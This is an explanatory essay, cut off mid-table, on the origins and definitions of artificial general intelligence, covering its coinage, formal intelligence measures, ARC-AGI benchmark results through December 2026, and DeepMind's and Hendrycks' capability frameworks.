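# Artificial general intelligence as the stated goal of AI companies: what the term means and how it shapes the debate about safety

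## Where the term came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a chess engine, which is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading companies say they are trying to build AGI, but they do not agree on what it is. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave no definition or test when he said in September 2026 that "the AGI era" had begun. The ambition to build such a system dates from the 1950s, and the phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997.

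### The original aim and the retreat from it

The founders of AI wanted to build machines with the breadth of the human mind. Their proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. It rested on the conjecture, which IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* quotes in part, that people can describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected to succeed soon. AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and fellow pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that success would take a generation.

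The programs of the period fell far short of this. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Simon and his colleague Allen Newell, broke a goal into subgoals and kept dividing them until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and sums in which letters stand for digits. Pennachin and Goertzel objected in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that these are not really general problems and that the program learned nothing from solving them. By the early 1970s funding agencies had grown sceptical and were pressing for applications. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, dates the field's turn to special-purpose systems to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to the difficulty of the original problem.

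A few large projects still pursued general intelligence. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in the mid-1980s, tried to write down all of common sense in formal logic. It produced a useful database but gradually moved away from the larger aim. Japan's Fifth Generation project promised, among other things, to build a computer within ten years that could carry on a casual conversation, but it did not deliver one. Many researchers concluded from the Japanese failure that building a whole mind at once was a bad idea. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this was the wrong lesson, and that the problem in this case was that the engineers had no theory of how the mind works to build from.

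Meanwhile, research on narrow tasks produced speech recognition, recommendation systems and IBM's Deep Blue, a chess program that beat the world champion. Researchers who still talked about human-level machines risked looking unrealistic. According to Pennachin and Goertzel, by the early 2000s work on general intelligence had a reputation somewhat like that of work on perpetual motion.

### A paper about war

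The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, a meeting about the proposed technique of building things molecule by molecule. The phrase already appears in the abstract he prepared for his conference poster. Goertzel and Legg, who later spread the term, both give the year as 1997, and the blog web3.lu gives the month as November.

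Gubrud wrote about the stability of peace between armed states. He argued that if countries could fully automate arms production, two roughly equal rivals would each have strong reasons to start building first and, once the arsenals were large, to strike first. People had restrained earlier arms races because they tire, make mistakes and balk at pointless wars, but a fully automated war machine would have no such restraint.

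He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and take a person's place at almost any stage of industrial or military work. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems did not have to imitate the brain or be conscious. He thought real systems would probably be only roughly human-like and would go beyond human equivalence. Even a machine that only reproduced human reasoning would have a practical advantage over people, since it would never need rest and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of education.

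Gubrud anticipated much of the later argument. He defined the term by what a system can do in place of a person, which is close to the definitions by ability that researchers now use and closer still to the definitions by economic output that companies have used. He also introduced the term in a warning, so it has been associated with catastrophe from the start, though he worried more about states with obedient machines than about machines that disobey.

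### The second coinage

Around 2002, two AI developers, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on approaches to broad, human-level AI and could not settle on a title. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not much like it but liked the alternatives less. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) supports the date, since it was announced as a forthcoming chapter in a volume with the phrase in its subtitle, *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

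Accounts of what followed disagree about dates. Goertzel remembers *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book he edited with Pennachin, as appearing in 2005, while IBM says he popularised the term in 2007. The publisher's record shows a hardcover released on 30 November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007, which would explain IBM's date but not Goertzel's. Goertzel and Pennachin described themselves as naming a body of work that had never had a name. But Gubrud's paper had already used the phrase, as they learned a few years later when someone pointed them to it. Goertzel says he and Gubrud finally met at the second AGI conference, which he places in 2010, but it was held in 2009, in Arlington, Virginia.

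The group wanted a separate word because "AI" no longer described their work. In the 2006 paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Wang complained that the mainstream worked on domain-specific problems when it should study general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment and cope with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang later wrote that many of these researchers saw AGI as simply the original AI, with a G added to distinguish it from mainstream AI.

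The complaint rested on a technical disagreement. Much narrow research was based on the assumption that solving well-defined subproblems one by one adds up to progress on the whole, which Pennachin and Goertzel accepted only in part. They argued that the best way to build one faculty in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated mind, so even a large number of good narrow programs might bring general intelligence little closer. On this view, general intelligence needed its own research programme. The evidence for the view was thin, since the two editors admitted that none of the approaches in their book had been very successful yet.

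The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for much the same idea. Goertzel objected that this made every existing system "weak", which seemed rude to the people who had built Deep Blue, and that philosophers already used the phrase for something else. "Human-level" was the respectable choice, and a special issue of AI Magazine, *Vol. 27 No. 2* (2006), opened with an editorial on achieving human-level intelligence. Goertzel (2007) noted the mainstream workshops using that term but said he did not like it. "General intelligence" also appealed because it recalled the *g* factor, psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel conceded that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a completely clear idea of what intelligence is.

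The term had no agreed meaning at first. Gubrud had said that his systems need not be conscious. Pennachin and Goertzel described a program that solves varied problems in varied domains and also controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". By 2012 the short definition no longer mentioned an inner life. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later collection, Wang and Goertzel described research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, including the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. On this reading, AGI depends mostly on what a system can learn, so a machine could qualify while still knowing rather little.

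A small research community formed around the term. Its first workshop took place on 20 and 21 May 2006. *AGI 2006*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, gives the location as Washington, though other accounts give the suburb of Bethesda. About 40 researchers came, by Wang's count. The organisers said the field was poised to move from "narrow AI" to human-level and more broadly general intelligence, according to KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006). The first full conference was held at the University of Memphis on 1 to 3 March 2008 (dblp, *AGI 2008*) and accepted 49 papers, according to the list for AGI-08. The conference has met every year since, and a journal began in 2009.

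### From a field to a finishing line

Legg, one of the people who had coined the term, brought it into industry when he co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. That August, at a conference beside San Francisco Bay, Hassabis started to say that he would talk about approaches to building something, hesitated, and then said "AGI", according to an article on the website of SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers. OpenAI started in 2015 and later included the term in its Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*.

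In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg said he had proposed the term AGI as the name of a field of study. Then people online began asking when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a category of machine. Predicting when a machine will arrive requires a more precise definition than naming a field, which can keep a vague name for decades. Legg allowed that it was perhaps a mistake not to have defined the term at the start, but he still thinks people needed it. He argued that "advanced AI" would not have worked because AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is advanced but extremely narrow.

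In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, Musser writes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has slipped. That is fair, but the meaning was never very firm. Wang, who has been in the field from its beginning, complains more specifically that the media and large companies have led many people to equate AGI with large language models, and that these people have not heard of the other approaches.

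### Neighbouring terms and basic vocabulary

Several other terms overlap with AGI. Strong AI, as the philosopher John Searle used the term, is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, whereas AGI concerns what a system can do. Human-level AI is measured against human performance, but the term leaves open how broad that performance must be, and many writers use it as a synonym for AGI. Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whether or not any single system is general. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in most or all mental tasks. Legg says that every precise definition of superintelligence he has tried has had some significant problem.

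A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT is the most familiar product of this kind. An agent is a system that works towards a goal in steps. For example, an agent given a programming job might write some code, run it, read the error message and try again. Most current agents are language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems with each other and with people. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models.

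### What the best systems can do in December 2026

The strongest models, working as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical results that people had long failed to prove. They also do well on some tests designed to resist memorised knowledge. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent enters unfamiliar environments without written instructions and must work out the goal and how each environment behaves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran it through the same software it uses for every company's models, and 99.9% through software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, according to the AGI Society. Because the model was the same both times, the gap is a reason to treat any single score with care. Abilities are still uneven, and the weak spots change quickly. In December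 2025 Legg told the Google DeepMind podcast that models knew far more languages than any person, but were poor at learning new skills over an extended period, as someone does in a new job, and unreliable at judging from a picture whether a distant car is bigger than a near one. He expected such gaps to close within a few years. Astra's result is evidence of fast learning inside an unfamiliar puzzle, which differs from getting better at a job over several months.

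## Narrow and general systems, and whether generality must resemble human thought

### Breadth and skill

Abilities this uneven do not fit on a single scale from narrow to general, because such a scale confuses breadth (the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do) with skill (how well it does them). Musser points out that the two vary independently. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any human but can do nothing else, while the first large language models could attempt almost any task put into words but did many of them badly.

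| System | Breadth | Skill compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Far above anyone |
| Deep Blue | One game with fixed rules | Above the world champion |
| AlphaFold | Predicting the shapes of proteins | Far above what anyone could do by hand |
| An early large language model | Almost anything in text | Mostly poor and unreliable |
| GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent | Text, mathematics, programming and most work at a computer | From patchy to better than nearly all experts |

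The last row hides a lot of variation between tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can fill in a US tax return, update customer records and test a website, and it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Any single position on the skill axis therefore averages over uneven abilities, which is a problem for schemes that use the same two axes, such as Google DeepMind's performance levels.

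Breadth is ambiguous too, because a system might have a large fixed set of skills or a small one that it can quickly extend. Deep Blue had neither. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, would still be formidable, but engineers would have to rework the machine. Two well-known mathematical definitions of intelligence are meant to capture this flexibility, but they differ on whether humans should be the standard.

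### Legg and Hutter's formula

The chess example comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Legg and Hutter wanted to measure the intelligence of any possible agent with a single number. They informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. An intelligent player would eventually notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

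The formula adds up the agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
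- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. This quantity, called Kolmogorov complexity, is low for anything with a simple pattern. A string of a trillion zeros is very long, but a very short program can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it.
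- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter note that intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although a polynomial that also fits the four numbers gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns should do better on average, so simple environments count for more.

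Suppose only two environments existed. In one, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous action. The shortest description of this game takes 2 bits, which gives it a weight of 1/4. The other is chess, with a 6-bit description and a weight of 1/64. A chess engine that earns 0 in the alternating game and 1 at chess scores 0 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/64, or about 0.016. A modest learner that earns 0.8 in the alternating game and 0.1 at chess scores 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/64, or about 0.202, nearly thirteen times as much. A real description of chess would take far more than 6 bits, so the gap would be much wider. Legg and Hutter accept that, by their measure, Deep Blue ranks below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one.

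Nobody can calculate the score exactly. E contains infinitely many environments, and no general method can find K. Proving that a program is the shortest one that does a job requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always tell which ones will stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning estimates can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close they are.

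Legg and Hutter have a reasonable defence. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, and nobody can check for every regularity either, yet the definition is still useful because it specifies what partial tests are testing for. The choice of weights is harder to defend. Each weight depends on the length of the shortest program, which varies with the programming language. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but ten extra bits divide a weight by 1,024, which could easily change which of two agents ranks higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, there is no obvious reason why the alternating game should count for so much more than chess or nursing.

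Legg and Hutter were unsure whether a human would score especially high on their measure, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that it is a mistake to measure every possible mind on a single scale. Any measure needs a defined range of tasks, he says, and the only range people can currently assess is the one that matters to people. He also thinks that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by giving a program enough built-in knowledge or practice data. The program can then excel at one game and still be unable to cope with a new one.

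He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some averaging over possible courses of training, each task contributes this much to a system's score:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The value weights the task by how much it matters. The other terms, apart from skill, compare the lengths of computer programs. Chollet expresses them as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

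- Priors are the part of that solution which the system already contains before training starts. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
- Experience is the relevant information that training gives the system and that it has not already absorbed. If a fast learner masters a task in ten steps, the next ninety add nothing to its total. A slow learner that needs all hundred has all hundred counted against it.
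- Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that is still missing when the system's initial knowledge is combined with the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. If that program also does well enough in the final test, the difficulty is zero, because the test contained nothing really new.

For example, imagine two systems that reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first began with 0.1 of the solution and gained 0.3 from training, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The second began with 0.3 and gained 0.5, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. Chollet's formula rates the first twice as highly for this task because it needed half as much starting knowledge and training combined.

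The formula depends on shortest programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's, it cannot be computed. Chollet presents it only as a guide for building tests, not as the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but raises a fair doubt about whether it is all people mean by the word. An elderly doctor who struggles with new software, for example, may still be the most intelligent person in the hospital.

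### What the ARC-AGI results measure

The ARC-AGI tests are the practical substitute for the formula. Their puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that people seem to be born with, which Chollet divides into four kinds: objects that hold together and persist, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with the unexplained games described in the previous section.

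Machines have improved very quickly on both. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at 20 cents per task. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% a year later, with four teams above 85%.

Scoring on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions the player uses. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as a baseline set by people who were seeing the games for the first time. The best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. By December the scores looked like this:

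| Model | ARC Prize's standard software | Software that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard software still lets a model keep notes, but only those it chooses to write. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

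ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. On these games, with the more helpful software, the best models now meet the efficiency part of that definition. Chollet's formula is more demanding because its denominator also includes what a system knew before the game, while the count of actions covers only what it learns during the game. His paper says that the test should not be used to compare AI systems with more extensive prior knowledge than it assumes, and a language model trained on a large part of the internet has far more. The scores therefore show that these models learn very fast after an enormous amount of preparation.

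It is hard to say how much the preparation matters. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, so at least some of these puzzles do not require web-scale training. But the developers' own ideas also count as priors. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry, built on a freely available Chinese model, that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Its agents try short batches of actions, then record in files which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. Nobody trained the model on the test games, but Frieder supplied this method of investigation, and he attributes the result to many such choices rather than to any single component.

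ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, because the ability to apply known ideas no longer distinguishes systems from people.

### The objection that people are specialised

Chollet uses humans as the standard while describing human intelligence as highly specialised. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think this is a contradiction and want to drop the word "general". One of the paper's four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and long-standing critic of the focus on large language models.

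They argue that evolution shaped people for the tasks that kept them alive. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, but chess is easier than walking for computers, which suggests that our sense of difficulty reflects what we evolved to do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, yet it is not especially hard to write a program that beats him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. On this account, people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive the tasks they cannot do.

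Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can be good at everything, but they say a brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these. Even if the brain can in principle compute anything, a real person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

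They are right about that, but it does little to weaken the idea of AGI as most people use the term, which compares one system's breadth with another's. A system that matched people across the whole range of human work would be general in a sense that Deep Blue is not, even if both are equally far from universal. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a more careful version of the objection. He argues that generality exists only relative to a stated collection of tasks and a stated frequency for each of them, so "human-level" is a social comparison and not a definition. He also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as general. If the pass mark is success on 95% of tasks and a system achieves exactly 95%, a slight increase in the share of tasks it fails is enough to disqualify it. A system that passes by a wide margin would survive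 the same change, so the result is a reason to publish the task mix and the margin rather than to give up on measuring breadth.

Goldfeder and colleagues also object to building broad systems. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem, and argue that training one system on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins, and they doubt that a system that also folded laundry would predict protein structures as well. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, while the problems people care about share a great deal of structure. Chollet draws a different conclusion from the theorem, which is that a learner needs good assumptions about its world and that humans have them.

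Recent experience also counts against the strong version of the argument. Astra does research-level mathematics and fills in tax forms with the same model. Goldfeder and colleagues can reply that large models often send different inputs to different groups of internal parameters, so they too succeed through specialisation. That may well be true, but they would be conceding the practical point, since users would still have one system that does many things. The argument is stronger for scientific tools such as AlphaFold, where a small gain in accuracy is very valuable and nobody needs the tool to do anything else.

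They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. This is AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. To build it, they favour self-supervised learning, in which a system finds structure in unlabelled data, and world models, which are internal simulations that a system can use for planning.

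This goal has some advantages. It does not treat human performance as the endpoint, and it rewards learning instead of a growing list of skills. But a system that can learn to beat people at anything they do would more than satisfy most definitions of AGI, so the proposal asks for more breadth than the term it is supposed to replace. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks count as useful, and that choice largely determines what is measured. Developers can also increase a system's speed of learning by loading it with relevant knowledge in advance, the same weakness Chollet identified in measuring skill. His formula at least gives less credit when a system has been prepared this way.

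### Whether a general system must think as people do

Legg and Hutter place no conditions on how an agent works internally. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons, and only its results affect the score. Critics who find this too permissive have quite different requirements for a machine.

Searle's standard was understanding, and in 1980 he argued that running the right program is not enough to meet it. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book, which lets him answer notes in Chinese so well that people outside think he speaks the language. The man understands none of the notes. Whether or not Searle was right, a room with a good enough rule book never makes a mistake that a speaker would not. Goldfeder and colleagues set aside the question of understanding because it gives engineers no test that a system could fail.

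Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who writes about the gap between human and machine intelligence, points out that many researchers who study people and animals doubt that the "cognitive" abilities in definitions of AGI can be separated from the bodily, emotional and social experience through which people acquire them. If they are right, systems without that experience should keep having trouble with the physical and social world. Legg's example of the cars in a picture would fit that prediction. But he expects that gap to close, and if it does so without robots or anything like a childhood, the researchers' case will be weaker.

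The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that nobody can produce human-like intelligence by training on examples of human behaviour, because the computation required becomes infeasible as situations grow more complex. They add that matching people on tests does not make a system a good model of the human mind. That point is correct, and many AI researchers would accept it. Their mathematical result is weaker evidence about the limits of what companies can build, because proofs of this kind concern the hardest cases, and real behaviour may have regularities that make it much easier to learn. Planning, for example, is also intractable in the worst case, but people and machines do it all the time.

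Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. His criterion is efficiency, close to Chollet's, so a small system that learned in a completely different way from humans would meet it.

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of these views because the best models match people's results by what appears to be a different route. A person sees moving objects on the screen, while the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of colour numbers at each step. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, which it wrote in its own shorthand and used to track the game and plan its moves. Zeng and colleagues deliberately make models do something similar. The model writes the game's mechanism as a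 program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan.

If only performance counts, Astra has learned the games, and more efficiently than most people. Searle would deny that it understands them, and Bach would object to how much it had to read first. Neither objection changes Astra's results on the levels it has finished, and that seems to settle the matter for the purpose of defining AGI. It would be strange to say that a system that can learn and do everything people can is not general because of how it does it.

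How a system reaches its answers matters for predicting what it will do on untested tasks. In a small example from Chollet, a program learns that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". It could use the rule that positive numbers are true, or it could store both examples and copy the label of the nearer one. Both methods label these two numbers correctly. Given −0.1, however, the rule gives "false", while the nearest-example method gives "true" because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. Anyone who knew how the two methods worked could have predicted this disagreement, but nobody could have done so from the earlier scores alone.

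In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best model, did very badly on ARC-AGI-3, although it had helped to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the standard test software, which did not carry the model's reasoning forward from one move to the next. Once it could keep its reasoning, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Someone who judged Sol as they would judge a gifted mathematician would not have expected it to fail at a simple puzzle game, because people do not forget their reasoning after every move.

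Reasoning from the mechanism can also go wrong. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat LeCun's argument that language models are unsuited to long tasks because they produce text piece by piece and their errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error, the chance of getting through 500 steps is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Yet agents built on these models now often finish day-long software tasks. The calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent, but an agent that runs its own code can find and fix them. A prediction has to account for the whole system, including its tools, and outsiders often know little about that system. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but said that not knowing how it works made him less confident about what it can and cannot do.

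People usually deal with such ignorance by treating one ability as evidence of others. An employer who assumes that an applicant with a good physics degree can also write an email is relying on the correlation between abilities that underlies the *g* factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean this correlation more than the number of things a person can do. He tested for it in 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. On four benchmarks, one common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models specialised for reasoning. The groups contained eight and four models, so the decline may be partly chance, and 64% is still higher than the 40–60% typical of tests on people. The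 correlations also compare models only with one another. A model that beats its rivals at physics will probably beat them at other things too, but that does not mean it can do whatever a human physicist can.

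## Defining AGI by measured abilities

A model's success in one area is weak evidence of its success in another, so evaluators need to test many abilities separately and compare each with what people can do. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for such comparisons in 2023 and, in 2026, a list of ten abilities to test. Between those two proposals, a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a definition that gives each model a score out of 100. All three proposals compare machines with people, but they use different groups of people, and the choice of group can determine whether a model counts as AGI.

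### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and five colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier definitions, including the Turing test and the one in OpenAI's Charter, and proposed a framework called "Levels of AGI". They argue that a definition should depend on what a system can do, not on how it works or whether anyone uses it. A system able to do an accountant's job would count even if the law barred it from doing that job. An AGI would not need a body, but it would need to learn new skills and know when to ask for help.

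They wanted stages instead of a single finishing line, like the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

| Level | Cut-off | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online services that pass small tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
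| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Each system is compared with adults who have the skill in question, so its English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level by meeting the cut-off on most mental tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging AGI overall.

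The standard for Competent AGI is higher than "50th percentile" suggests. An ordinary adult may be an average writer and an average worker in one occupation, but hardly anyone is as capable as the average tax lawyer, the average Korean translator and the average software engineer. No human would qualify as Competent if the list of tasks contained many specialised skills, though a large share of adults might if it contained mostly everyday ones.

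Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, are compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people can't do every task either, and they want a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. Without such a benchmark, the levels are more useful for showing that a system falls short than for showing that it qualifies, because a sceptic only has to find ordinary tasks that the system cannot do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to another weakness. The choice of tests, the certification of results and any revision of the levels all remain linked to DeepMind, which also builds systems that would be tested.

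The framework also classes every system as either narrow or general, which leaves no way to record that one system covers most office work while another covers only mathematics and programming. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), replaces the two categories with five grades based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

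The levels help explain why two people can agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition to Exceptional AGI, and Legg's, a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically can, to Competent AGI. A 2023 argument that language models were already AGI fits only the Emerging level.

Autonomy has a separate scale with six levels. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 1, AI is a tool that automates small parts of a task, and at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator, at level 4 an expert that leads the work under human guidance, and at level 5 an agent that acts on its own. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people choose which level to use. For example, a company could restrict a superhuman system to checking grammar.

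This separation matters for safety because Morris and colleagues associate misalignment and concentration of power mainly with full autonomy. They expected full autonomy to become practical with Exceptional AGI, but said an uneven system might be ready for it earlier in the tasks it does best. Software engineering looks like such a case, since agents now finish day-long jobs.

### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

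*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the kind of task list that the levels lack. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. The theory has three tiers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow ones such as remembering a list at the bottom. Nearly all major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-on-one now follow it, at least loosely.

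Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from the theory and give each one 10 points:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around a friend's dates | 0 | 7 |
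| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
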